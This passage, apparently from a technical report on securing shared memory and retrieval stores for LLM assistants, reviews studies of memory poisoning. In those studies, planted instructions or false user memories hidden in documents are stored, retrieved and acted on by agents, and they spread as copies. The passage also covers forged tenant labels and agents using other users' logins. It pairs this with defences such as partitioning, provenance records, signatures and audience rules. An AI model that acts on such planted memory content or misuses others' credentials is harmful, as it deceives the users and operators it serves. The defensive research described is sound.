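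The first experiment used 93 trajectories, each within one type of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems. Four systems stored some form of the planted instruction in at least about 98% of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61%. The agent retrieved it in 33% of later tasks with Graphiti, the lowest share, and in 90% with A-MEM, the highest. In one Graphiti run, the store held the planted text word for word, but the search returned only facts extracted from it, which left out the instruction.

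The agent acted on the planted instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks. When it retrieved the instruction, it acted on it about a quarter of the time with four of the systems and 14% of the time with Mem0. With A-MEM, the agent retrieved the instruction in 90% of tasks and acted on it in 23% of those, which gives the overall 21%. Multiplying by the storage rate as well would count storage failures twice, because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the system stored nothing.

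Yang and colleagues then had an LLM rewrite the planted text for each memory system, using feedback from a separate practice environment. This raised the share of later tasks affected to between 9% and 46%. With Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the rate at which the agent acted on what it retrieved rose from 24% to 64%.

The instruction also spread. When an agent carries out a planted instruction, the record of that session may contain the instruction again, which the memory system saves as a new entry. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these copies before the rewriting, and 37% to 63% did afterwards. Some sessions retrieved only copies, so deleting the original entry would not have protected them.

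In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether harmless memories dilute the attack. They ran 31 trajectories that mixed all four types of work, first with an empty memory and then with one that already held about 50 harmless conversations. Each cell below shows the rate with the empty memory, then the rate with the filled one.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Runs with at least one success |
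|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The systems stored the instruction about as often as before, so the harmless memories mainly reduced retrieval. Even with a filled memory, the agent using Memora acted on the instruction at least once in 45.2% of runs. It did so in only 5.3% of later tasks, but an average run had about 21 of them. For an assistant that can issue refunds, the rate per run is probably more useful than the rate per task, since even one wrong refund loses money.

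The size of the store may also be a poor guide to how well it dilutes an attack, because Dana's ticket competes only with entries that are close to Mei's question. If the store has just one chunk about refunds without a return, ten thousand cleaning tips won't push the ticket out of the results.

### False memories about the user

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. Here too, a single user gives an assistant a document from elsewhere, and text hidden in it gets the assistant to save a false memory about that user, such as a preference for a brand or a habit of uploading files to a certain address. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

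The storage tests used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory was aimed at what the assistant says, and in the other 200, at what it does with its tools. When the model controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories aimed at what it says and 91.5% of those aimed at its tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

Rates were generally lower when a separate LLM decided what to save. This LLM saw the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the false memory first had to appear in the answer. For GPT-5.5, the rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%.

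Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later use of false memories separately from whether models saved them. They put the memories into the store whether or not the attack had got that model to save them. When a false memory was in the model's context and the user asked about a related subject, it influenced 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of tasks with tools. On unrelated subjects, it influenced 0% to 6% of conversations and 6% to 17% of tasks with tools.

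These later-use rates can make two models look vulnerable even when attacks succeed far more often against one, because they leave out whether the model stores and retrieves the false memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the false memory in 60% of related tasks in this test. But when Pulipaka and colleagues ran the stages together, it stored only 3 of 100 false memories about actions, then retrieved and acted on all three, an end-to-end rate of 3%. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the storage, retrieval and action rates (79.0% × 98.7% × 83.3%) gives an end-to-end rate of 65%.

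How often false memories were retrieved also depended on the retrieval method. An LLM that selected relevant memories retrieved the false ones about actions in fewer than 20% of unrelated tasks. A similarity search that always returned the five nearest of 40 to 60 memories retrieved them in 98% or 99% of those tasks. The espresso company's search works like the similarity search.

Telling models to ignore memory requests in documents helped some more than others. On Kimi-K2.6, the best version of these instructions cut the storage rate for false memories about behaviour from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attack was adapted to the instructions. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed at zero even after the adaptation.

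### Contamination without an attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from MemoryDojo's, again examines several users sharing one store, but without an attacker. In its example, one user asks an agent to count patients "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves the explanation. When another user asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of the correct 0.

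They wrote 34 reasonable conventions of this kind. Some defined a term, some changed how to process data, such as rounding costs, and some set a way of working, such as leaving out messages with links when counting a user's activity. They then gave the agent, running on GPT-4o, related tasks from other users, using only tasks it completed correctly without the convention in the store. Two of the three test sets used EHRAgent's shared memory, and the third used a Slack assistant whose users share the full conversation history.

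With the convention in the store, the outcome was wrong in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. These are end-to-end rates, but the researchers chose the tasks because a convention might affect them, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The results still show that a shared store can mislead people even if every writer is honest and every statement was correct for the person who made it.

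Yang and colleagues also tried cleaning each record before the agent saved it. An LLM rewrote the record to keep the reusable content and remove personal conventions, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate the two. The contamination rate fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU, and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

The difference came from what the agents stored. The Slack assistant's history is conversation, so removing a sentence removes the convention, but EHRAgent also saves the code it wrote. The cleaning step could delete the sentence about rounding costs, but the command to round remained in the saved code, and the agent copied it for the next user. Conventions about ways of working were the hardest to remove because they affected the whole structure of the code. On MIMIC-III, their rate fell only from 44% to 41%.

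The espresso company would have the same problem if its assistant saved database queries. Ravi might ask for "recent" refunds, explain that he means the past seven days, and get a correct list. If the assistant then reuses his query for Mei's monthly report, her total will be too low. She may well not notice, since 98% of the failures on eICU before cleaning were wrong answers rather than missing ones.

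## Dividing the store by user, team and tenant

Ravi's definition of "recent" could spoil Mei's report because the assistant keeps everyone's entries in one pool and searches all of it for every question. The company can divide the pool so that most entries never come up for most people. This prevents ordinary leaks and reduces the number of people a planted entry can reach.

### What a pooled search returns

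One test in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) simulated a retailer with 53 customers, 115 support tasks and notes from 910 earlier sessions. In 86 of the 115 tasks, a search across all customers' notes returned another customer's record among the five nearest results.

This made no visible difference to the agent's work. Its score stayed between 97 and 99 whether it had no memory, pooled notes or notes divided by customer. It accessed another customer's account in one task under each condition, including the one without memory. The paper treats this result as a limit of the problem it studies, not as evidence that memory is safe in retail. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have approved this store, even though the search fetched another customer's record in three quarters of the tasks.

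In their MemLeak experiments, Mudgal and colleagues also tested three fixes for pooled retrieval. Lin and colleagues report that each can block the leak on its own:

- **Partitioning the store**, so that the search never touches another user's entries.
- **Filtering by owner**, using metadata saved with each entry.
- **Checking the owner of whatever comes back**, before it enters the prompt.

A builder can combine them, so that a mistake in one doesn't cause a leak by itself.

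### Four layouts

| Layout | What a forgotten filter exposes | Cost | How sharing works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate database or index per tenant | Other users' entries within the same tenant | Each database needs its own backups and upgrades | Copy the entry into each tenant's database |
| A namespace (a named section of one database) per user | Nothing if every query must name a namespace; otherwise, whatever the default covers | Thousands of small sections | Copy the entry, or search a shared namespace as well |
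| One index with an owner or group field on every entry | Every entry in the index | One copy of each vector, but searches have to skip forbidden entries | Change the field |
| Row-level security in a relational database that also holds vectors | Usually nothing, because the database applies the check itself | One copy of each vector, plus a permission lookup | Change the permission tables |

Separate databases suit the software firm that serves the espresso company and forty other shops. If each shop's database has its own password, a query run over the espresso company's connection can't reach the other shops' data. The code can still open the wrong database, so the step that matches a login to a database needs careful testing. Separate databases also make it awkward to share documents. If ten shops sell the same grinder, the firm has to store ten copies of its manual and correct each one.

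A namespace per user works well for the facts that the assistant saves from Dana's chats, since nobody else needs them. It works poorly for tickets, because Ravi would have to search thousands of namespaces to find similar cases. If the code doesn't name a namespace, it is safer for the software to return an error than to use a default. Spring AI, a Java framework for building LLM applications, used a default conversation ID in its chat memory when the developer didn't set one. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, warns that this could expose data between users and rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10.

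An owner field makes sharing easy, but every operation that accesses the data must filter on that field, not only search. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a production memory service. Each tenant's agents belonged to groups called fleets, and the service's rules limited what an agent could read from other fleets. But the function that fetched a single memory by its ID checked only the tenant, so an agent with a low trust level could read another fleet's memory if it had the ID. After a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 attempts to repeat the read failed.

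Row-level security moves the filter from the application into the database. In PostgreSQL, which can store vectors with the pgvector extension, an administrator writes a policy once and the database applies it to every query on that table. A query still returns only the permitted rows if the developer forgets to include the filter. Superusers bypass these policies, and by default the table's owner does too, so an application that connects as the owner is unprotected unless that default is changed. Many applications use one database account for all their users, so they have to tell the database which user each request is for and clear that identity before the next request.

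The espresso company can combine layouts. It could have its own database, with tickets and manuals in one table under row-level security and a namespace for each customer's chat memories. Dana's saved memories would then no longer reach other customers, nor would they reach Ravi and Mei. Ravi and Mei could still read her tickets, which they need.

### How much storage the copies take

A search is faster when the index contains only entries that the user may read. The simplest way to arrange this is to build an index for each role and copy shared entries into all the relevant ones. One million vectors of 1,024 four-byte numbers take

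1,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

before counting the texts and the links between entries. If the company copies every vector into 20 role indexes, they take about 82 GB. Most roles can read only part of the data, so the real multiple is usually lower.

*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured these multiples with a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. The baseline was one shared PostgreSQL index with row-level security, which filtered the results after the search. The paper compared it with an index per role, an index per combination of roles, and its own compromise, also called HoneyBee. The table gives storage and speed relative to the shared index, with every method finding about 95% of the correct results.

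| How the company assigns permissions | Share of documents an average user may read | Storage, index per role | Storage, index per combination | HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times as fast with 1.4× storage |
| At random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9× storage |
| Two levels of roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | More than twice as fast with about 3× storage |
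| Two levels of roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain |

At 408 times the storage, the 4.1 GB of vectors would grow to about 1.7 TB. An index per combination was only slightly faster than an index per role, so it is hard to justify.

HoneyBee starts with one index for everyone. It repeatedly takes the largest index that serves several roles and moves roles from it into a new index, choosing the move that saves the most estimated search time per unit of storage added. It stops when it reaches the storage limit.

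It also keeps all of a role's documents together in at least one index, because the estimated search time grows with the logarithm of the index's size. With base-10 logarithms, searching two indexes of 1,000 entries takes 3 + 3 = 6 units of time, while searching one index of 2,000 takes about 3.3. The method works best when permissions follow a hierarchy, because random permissions leave few groups of documents that it can separate cleanly.

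*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a finer way to divide the data. Its methods, VEDA and a faster version called EffVeda, first group entries into blocks according to exactly which roles may read them, then copy or merge blocks so that each search has fewer places to look.

Suppose the espresso company has a million entries: 300,000 for administrators only, 500,000 for support staff and administrators, and 200,000 for everyone. An index per role would hold 1,000,000 + 700,000 + 200,000 = 1.9 million vectors, or about 7.8 GB. The company could instead keep the three blocks and copy only the public one into the staff block:

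- Customers search the original public block.
- Support staff search the enlarged staff block.
- Administrators search the enlarged staff block and their own.

This requires storing 1.2 million vectors, or about 4.9 GB, and no search includes a forbidden entry. Merging the public and staff blocks would take no extra storage, but a customer's search would cover 700,000 entries, 500,000 of them forbidden.

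VEDA makes the most useful copies first and merges blocks once it reaches the storage limit. At query time, it first searches the indexes that contain only permitted entries. If it needs ten results, it uses the distance of the tenth-best one to check whether a wider search of the mixed indexes could still improve the answer. It scans very small blocks in full, which is faster than using a graph.

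Across three datasets and several storage limits, VEDA was about 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee, and EffVeda was about 8 to 33 times as fast. On one set of a million vectors, VEDA took 77 to 1,339 seconds to plan the division, while EffVeda took 2 to 4 seconds. Each query in these comparisons came from a user with a single role. Han and colleagues found that one shared index with a filter is more efficient for users who can read a large part of the data.

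HoneyBee's and VEDA's mixed indexes still need a permission filter, so developers could still forget to apply one. Both methods also work with roles, which can't fully describe what Dana may read, because she may read her own tickets but not those of other customers with the same role. Giving each customer its own role would create thousands of tiny blocks, so tickets need an owner field. With only 4.1 GB of vectors, the company should probably start with one copy and add more only if searches become too slow.

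### Facts that belong to a group

Some facts belong neither to one person nor to everyone. Collaborative Memory, which Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed in 2025, has a private tier and a shared tier. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating the two under access policies. According to Lin and colleagues, it represents permissions as a graph that links principals to resources and can change over time. Mei's draft notes would go in the private tier and the published refund policy in the shared one.

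Someone has to set those policies, which is harder for remarks made in conversation. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, takes the audience from the conversation itself. The system labels each entry with the people who were present when it recorded the entry. If it can't tell who they were, it refuses to save anything. An entry m may later enter the prompt for a conversation C at time t only if it is still current and

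V(C) ⊆ A for some A ∈ AuthSets(m, t)

V(C) is the set of people who can see the conversation now. AuthSets(m, t) contains the entry's original audience and any other audiences that someone has explicitly approved. At least one of these audiences must include every current viewer.

Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant whose owner belongs to every audience. Suppose Mei's assistant is in a chat with her, Ravi and Dana, and Ravi says there that Dana's new grinder will arrive on Friday. Mei has told Ravi privately that he can refund up to €200 without asking her. The cleaning guide is public.

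| Who can see the conversation | Delivery date | Refund limit | Cleaning guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei, Ravi and Dana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mei and Dana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mei and Ravi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mei alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system can't tell | No | No | Yes |

The refund limit stays out of the group chat even if Ravi asks for it, because Dana would see the answer. A separate memory for each conversation would also protect the limit, but the assistant could not then tell Dana her delivery date in a chat without Ravi.

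Mei can approve another audience for an entry. If she approves {Mei, Dana} for the refund limit, the assistant may use it with Dana or with Ravi, but not in the chat with both of them, because neither {Mei, Ravi} nor {Mei, Dana} contains all three people and the rule never combines the sets. The rule is strict, since everyone in the chat may know the limit by then, but it stops the assistant from going beyond what Mei approved.

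### Testing the audience rule

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations between several people. Some questions came with up to eight similar facts about other participants, which competed for places in the prompt. Two separate implementations of the rule, one using a flat store and the other a graph, had the same recall, meaning the share of the permitted evidence needed for an answer that appeared among the five retrieved entries.

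| Retrieval method | Prompts with a forbidden entry | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search without scoping | 82,266 of 100,000 | 0.674 |
| Separate memory for each session | None | 0.740 |
| Search first, then remove forbidden entries | None | 0.972 |
| Audience rule, both implementations | None of 200,000 | 0.972 |

The design guarantees the zero for the audience rule, because the code removes forbidden entries before ranking the rest. The test mainly confirms that Liu implemented the rule correctly. The 82% exposure rate comes from histories full of competing facts, so it isn't an estimate of how often real group chats leak.

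The audience rule also improved recall of facts users were entitled to see, because forbidden facts no longer took up places in the results. On questions about facts that had changed over time, recall without scoping fell from 0.974 with no competing facts to 0.616 with eight, while recall with the audience rule stayed at 0.974. Filtering after the search did equally well here because it started with 20 candidates, and the eight competing facts never filled all 20 places.

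Liu also predicted that the rule would reduce the number of answers that mistook one person's facts for another's. This happened in 7 of 9,984 answers without scoping and in none of the nearly 20,000 answers with it. Seven cases were too few for the planned statistical test, so the study could not confirm the prediction.

The guarantee also depends on identifying everyone correctly. If the system mistakes Dana's email address for Ravi's, it will apply the rule correctly but to the wrong person.

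### What sharing is worth

The safest division would give every user a private memory and share nothing, but the assistant would then have to learn the same lessons again for each user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost when nothing is shared. Its system, ShareMem, shares procedures but keeps each user's preferences private. For the espresso company, a shared procedure might be to check whether a customer prefers a repair or a replacement. The assistant would then look up Dana's preference. The software restricts the search to her preferences, so the model can't retrieve anyone else's.

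Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with a system that gave each user the same kinds of memory but shared none of it between users. The table shows the gain in points out of 100.

| Benchmark | Qwen 3.6-27B | DeepSeek v4-flash | Gemma 4-26B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (steps on websites) | 4.10 | 3.79 | 2.46 | 2.35 |
| VitaBench 2.0 (deliveries, shops and travel) | 2.16 | 2.46 | 1.34 | 1.25 |
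| MemoryCode (coding over several sessions) | 2.91 | 0.16 | 1.39 | 0.94 |

Sharing helped in every case, but only slightly. The Mind2Web test also favoured sharing by leaving out each user's own experience of the website in question.

Another version also retrieved other users' preferences, marked as hints. Its average score was lower than ShareMem's with every model on both benchmarks where it was tested. On MemoryCode, three of the four models did worse with this version than with no sharing at all. Withholding personal preferences from other users therefore protected privacy and usually improved scores.

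Wang and colleagues found larger gains with MIXUA, a memory system for groups that use several different agents. It assigns each lesson to one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or all users and agents. In a test with five synthetic users and seven agents, a separate memory for each user-agent pair raised the task completion rate by 4.3 points over no memory. A single shared memory raised it by 11.5 points, and MIXUA by 16.3. MIXUA retained 89% of users' stated preferences, compared with 11% for the single shared memory.

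To protect private facts, MIXUA splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part, which separate writers process. Protected content can be stored only in its owner's memory. At most 0.02% of Wang and colleagues' checks found a planted private fact where it didn't belong, but 3.6% found one user's preference in another user's memory. That rate would be too high if the leaked item were Mei's refund limit. This version of MIXUA also cost about 11 times as much per task as using no memory. A cheaper version cost about four times as much and gained 14 points.

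### Permission to read and whether an entry is right

Wang and colleagues place two limits on who should receive an entry e:

Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

Aud(e) is the audience of entry e. G(e) contains the users and agents for whom the entry is valid, and D(e) contains those who can receive it without learning private information about the user it came from. An access list enforces only D(e). Ravi's definition of "recent" contains nothing private, so Mei may read it, but the definition isn't valid for her report.

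In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues tested how users of shared stores can contaminate each other's results. On one set of hospital data, personal definitions of words spoiled 89% of other users' runs. A permission filter would not have prevented any of this contamination, because the stores were meant to be shared.

It would not stop Dana's false refund rule from reaching Mei either, since Mei is allowed to read every ticket. Under Liu's rule, a planted entry can't reach anyone outside its original audience, so something Dana tells Mei's assistant privately will never appear in Ravi's chats. But Mei belongs to every audience, so her private sessions can draw on everything anyone has told the assistant. Read scoping limits who a poisoned entry reaches, but a legitimately shared entry can still be false.

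## What to record with each chunk and memory

Dana's ticket still appears in Mei's results after the store is divided, but the application can treat it as a customer's claim instead of company policy if it knows a customer wrote it. Neither the embedding nor the text reliably shows this, so the program that stores the entry has to record that fact with it.

The table lists the fields of a full record, for chunks and memories alike. Each field serves a later decision.

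| Field | Content | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Source ID | The ticket, file or conversation behind the entry | Which entries to remove when someone deletes the source |
| Source version | The source's revision number | Whether the entry is out of date |
| Content hash | A short fingerprint computed from the text | Whether the text has changed, and whether a reload can skip it |
| Author | Who composed the words, and how the system knows | Whose claim this is, and what else to inspect after an attack |
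| Submitted by | The principal whose login brought the text in | Who answers for the upload |
| Saved by | The service or agent that wrote the entry | What to recheck if that program was faulty |
| Channel | Ticket form, email, chat, file server and so on | How much checking the text has had |
| Tenant | The customer or organisation | Which searches must never return it |
| Owner | The principal it belongs to | Whose private searches may include it, and who can have it deleted |
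| Permission reference | The item's address in the source system | Where to ask who may read it now |
| Copied ACL | The permitted groups, with version and time of copying | Which entries a search can skip |
| Created, ingested | The source's date and the index's date | Which of two conflicting texts is newer |
| Permission last checked | Date and time | Whether the copied ACL is recent enough to use |
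| Expiry | Date | When to stop retrieving the entry |
| Trust level | The kind of statement it is | What the assistant may use it to support |
| Parent entries | The entries it derives from | What else to remove if a parent turns out to be false |
| Embedding model version | The model that produced the vector | Which vectors a search can compare |

The last field matters because embeddings from two different models are not comparable. If the company changes models and re-embeds only new entries, Mei's question would match recent tickets properly, but its scores against the old refund manual would be almost meaningless. The manual could drop out of her results and leave Dana's ticket in them.

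A million records of about one kilobyte each take 1 GB, compared with 4.1 GB for the vectors in the earlier example. The company could save space by storing a document's shared fields once, but the fields used to filter searches usually have to be on every chunk.

### Records for a ticket and a salary document

The espresso company also has a 2026 salary document. An outside accountant wrote it, Mei uploaded it to the file server, and only administrators may open it.

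| Field | Dana's ticket, chunk 1 | Salary document, chunk 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Source ID | ticket/48213 | file/771 |
| Source version | 1 | 3 |
| Content hash | 9c1f… | 47ae… |
| Author | Dana, confirmed by login | Accountant named in the file, unconfirmed |
| Submitted by | Dana | Mei |
| Saved by | Ticket system | Loader |
| Channel | Web ticket form | File server |
| Tenant | Espresso company | Espresso company |
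| Owner | Dana | Administrators |
| Permission reference | Ticket system, item 48213 | File server, item 771 |
| Copied ACL | Dana, support staff, administrators; version 1, copied 2 November 2026, 09:15 | Administrators; version 6, copied 3 November 2026, 02:00 |
| Created | 2 November 2026, 09:14 | 14 January 2026 |
| Ingested | 2 November 2026, 09:15 | 3 November 2026, 02:00 |
| Permission last checked | 5 November 2026, 02:00 | 5 November 2026, 02:00 |
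| Expiry | 2 November 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Trust level | Customer's claim | Staff record |
| Parent entries | None | None |
| Embedding model version | 3 | 3 |

Each record needs an ACL for who may read the entry and a separate trust level for what the entry can support, because a single field such as "trusted: yes" can't express both. Many people may read the ticket, but nobody should accept it as refund policy. The few people who may read the salary document have good reason to rely on it.

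The trust levels here name kinds of statement because Dana is a good source on what is wrong with her grinder and a poor one on company policy. Code can then require an approved policy before the assistant applies a refund rule. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) instead used a score from 0 to 1 and removed anything below 0.6. The planted entries in those tests scored only 0.3 to 0.4, so the filter was bound to catch them. Thornton did not test planted text with a high score, which an attacker with a staff account would probably produce.

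### Author, uploader and agent

Many loaders have a single "author" or "created by" field and fill it with whatever identity is available, often the loader's own account. Every chunk in the store then has the same author, which makes the field useless.

The distinction matters most for saved memories, because a summary from Ravi's session can attribute Dana's claim to him. If the record names only the assistant instead, nobody can pick out the memories that came from Dana. The record should name Ravi as the submitter and the assistant as the program that saved the entry. Its parent field should point to Dana's ticket, whatever trust level and ACL the summary receives.

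*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a similar point about information in general. It distinguishes seven states of information, including retrieved, transformed, generated and remembered, and argues that each raises new questions about provenance, accuracy and retention. Its audit trail has one entry for each handoff between agents.

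Recording only the ingestion date can cause a less obvious error, because it makes old text look new. If the company reloads its files in November 2026, a refund policy from 2023 gets that month as its ingestion date. An assistant that prefers the newest text will choose it over the policy that replaced it in 2025, unless the record also contains the source's date. Anyone can set the modification date inside a file before uploading it, but the time at which the file server received that version is harder to fake.

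### Copying an ACL or storing a reference

A loader can copy the salary document's ACL onto each chunk, or it can store only the item number and let the application check permissions on the file server.

| | Copied ACL | Reference only |
|---|---|---|
| During a search | The database can skip forbidden chunks by itself | The application has to ask the source, before or after the search |
| After someone loses access | The old permission works until the next refresh | The next check obeys the change |
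| When the source is offline | Answers continue, on possibly outdated permissions | The application must refuse or guess |
| Complicated permissions | The loader has to translate them | The source applies its own rules |

A file's permissions are easy to translate incorrectly because they may include explicit denials, temporary links and rules inherited from its folder. A loader that copies only the list of permitted groups will give access to any member of those groups whom the source excludes.

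Copying group names is also safer than copying the names of a group's members. Suppose Ravi joins the administrators for a week, and the loader runs during that week. If the loader records each member's name, Ravi's name stays on the salary chunks after he leaves the group. If it records "administrators" and the application looks up his groups at each query, he loses access when he leaves.

Most companies with a large store will probably want both fields. The search uses the copied ACL to discard most forbidden entries quickly, and the application then checks the user's access to the few remaining documents at the source. This second check catches entries that the copied ACL wrongly allows, but it can't recover entries that the copy wrongly blocks, because the search has already discarded them. A person with new access may therefore have to wait until the loader refreshes the copy. The copy's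 version number helps the loader find outdated ACLs. If the file server has version 7 and the chunks have version 6, the loader needs to copy the ACL again.

### Who fills in the record

The company's server should fill in these fields from the authenticated session. Dana can edit anything her browser sends, including hidden form fields, so the server has to ignore any author or tenant in her request.

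A document's own text and metadata shouldn't raise its trust level either. Whoever writes a PDF can put any name in its author property and add a line such as "approved by the administrators" to the text. The loader may save the name as an unconfirmed author, as in the salary record. When Mei approves a policy, she should do so through her own login, and the server should record that approval.

Dana's text can influence the model, so the model shouldn't choose the values of these fields. The assistant's function for saving a memory should accept only the text, and the code around it should add the tenant, owner and parents. If the function also accepts an owner or a trust level, an instruction in a ticket could get the model to enter Mei as the owner or "approved policy" as the trust level.

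Models also make mistakes about permissions even when no one is attacking them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, describes an AI-driven filter that worked out which roles should have access. It had an F1 score of 0.89 over 389 queries, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

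### Missing labels, lost labels and false authors

Databases differ in how they handle missing values. If a filter selects entries whose sensitivity is not equal to "restricted", SQL leaves out rows with no sensitivity value, but MongoDB's "not equal" operator returns entries that lack the field. The same filter can therefore become unsafe when a company changes databases. Requiring the entry's ACL to contain one of the user's groups avoids this, because an entry without an ACL fails the check. The store can also reject any entry that lacks a required field.

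Thornton's experiments show how much data a missing label can expose. The system ran a permission-filtered similarity search, picked out the names of entities such as suppliers and employees in the results, and followed each name through a graph to other chunks that mentioned it. The names had no tenant label because they belonged to no single tenant, and the system did not check permissions again after following them. In a synthetic company with four tenants, 334 of 350 ordinary questions retrieved something the user had no right to see. With 50,000 Enron emails divided by department, 139 of 200 questions did.

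Thornton then checked the tenant and sensitivity of every item the graph returned, and rejected any with an empty tenant field. Nothing leaked, but the average number of permitted items in the prompt fell from 94 to 56 because the check also removed all the name nodes. Thornton suggests labelling each name with every tenant whose documents mention it, but has not tested this.

Splitting a document can lose a label that the original had. If the salary document has "Confidential" printed only on its first page, chunk 4 contains figures but no warning. The loader has to attach the file's permissions to every chunk before it writes any of them. A reviewer can check this with one query that counts restricted-file chunks with no ACL, which should return zero.

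Authors are especially easy to spoof in email, because a sender can put almost anything in the "From" line. If an outsider emails the espresso company as "Mei" and the company turns the message into a ticket with Mei as its author, the outsider has an entry under an administrator's name. Mail servers can check whether a message came from the domain it names, but this doesn't identify the person who sent it. The author should stay unconfirmed until the sender logs in. The record should also identify authors by account number, since Dana may be able to change her display name to Mei's.

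### Tests with wrong labels

Liu and colleagues cite Thornton for the claim that defences for graph-based retrieval remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are randomly corrupted. Thornton's results don't support this, because the permission check let nothing through in either of the paper's two separate tests.

In one test, Thornton randomly changed the sensitivity labels of up to 5% of the items in the graph. The average number of items in the prompt fell from 50 to 48 because some permitted items now had labels that were too strict. Nothing leaked, which Thornton attributes to the tenant labels that the test left correct. Tenant labels would not protect the espresso company's salary document from Ravi, because its tickets, manuals and salaries all belong to one tenant. If an error marked that document as public, Ravi would pass both the tenant check and the sensitivity check. Thornton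 did not test random errors in tenant labels, which are more dangerous in that design.

In the other test, an attacker put the target tenant's name on planted entries, at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. This didn't expose the target's documents, because they kept their own labels. But Thornton was measuring leaks, and a forged label can also help an attacker poison a store by getting the planted entry past the target's own tenant filter. Thornton warns that forgery could defeat the check if uploaders can set labels, and recommends regular audits against the source systems.

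An audit can start with a random sample of 300 labels. If 1% of all labels were wrong, the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a sample with no errors is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But in a store of a million chunks, even a 0.5% error rate means 5,000 wrong labels.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number that changes if a single character changes. The company can tell whether a chunk has changed since ingestion by computing its hash again and comparing it with the recorded one. This catches accidental changes, but not tampering by someone who can edit the database, because that person can replace the text and the hash together.

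A digital signature closes this gap. The ingestion service computes it from the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The secret key has to be stored where people who can edit the database can't reach it. The signature also has to cover the text and the metadata together, or an attacker could attach the author field from Mei's manual to Dana's ticket.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed this exact text and these fields, and that nobody has changed them since. Signatures could have exposed the overwritten memory files in the attack on Claude Code described earlier, provided the malicious script couldn't use the key. They don't prove that an entry is current, because last year's refund manual still has a valid signature. If the service accepted a forged email as Mei's, it will have signed an entry that names the wrong author.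 Dana's ticket would pass every check, since she did write that customers keep the machine.

Liu and colleagues list two memory defences that use signed provenance. MemLineage, by Ouyang and Hou, reduced the success rate of three attack families to zero, and Sharma's SMSR reduced that of another attack from 93% to 5.3% in 150 trials. These results are for each defence as a whole, so they don't show how much the signatures contributed.

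### Naming the owner where the model can read it

The database can filter on an owner field that the model never receives. *Whose Credential Is It?* tested what happens when the owner's name also appears in the prompt. It used AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into, and stored login details in the agent's memory. Passwords make misuse easy to detect in a test, but a real company should keep them out of memory.

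With 763 past logins in one pool, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Agents rarely used these logins, so the researchers built a harder case in which the memory lacked the user's own login for one app but contained another user's working login. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the wrong person's account, depending on how the memory was worded.

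| Model | List, no owner | List, owner tag at the end | Sentence, no owner | Sentence naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
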